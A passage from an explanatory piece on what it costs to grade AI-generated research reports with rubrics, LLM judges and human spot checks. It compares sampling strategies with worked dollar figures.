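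High stakes don't necessarily justify a rubric for a single report. At these error rates, even the $180 rules would pay off on one answer only if a wrong decision cost more than $4,500. With that much at stake, it makes more sense to pay an expert $90 to read the report.

### Human spot checks

Once the rules are written, spot checks can easily become the largest running cost. If a person takes two minutes to check a verdict, each check costs $2. Checking 5% of the verdicts on reports with 25 rules would cost an average of $2.50 per report, nearly 60 times the judge's fee with caching. If three judges disagreed on 15% of verdicts, as in *FinResearchBench II*, checking every disagreement would cost about $7.50 per report, plus the two extra judges' fees.

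A sample of fixed size is cheaper for a large benchmark, because its precision depends mainly on the number of verdicts checked, not on their share of the total. Checking 200 verdicts would cost $400, or 1.3 cents per report if the benchmark graded 30,000 reports. But a fair comparison needs a sample from each AI system. Checking 200 verdicts for each of 20 systems would cost $8,000, or 27 cents per report.

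Cell-by-cell grading makes each check cheaper. Someone who doubts a free-form grade may have to read the whole report, which would cost $90 at the pace of Han and colleagues' specialists. That would pay for 45 checks of individual verdicts if the judge has quoted the relevant passages. Blind checks would take longer because the checker would have to find the evidence unaided.
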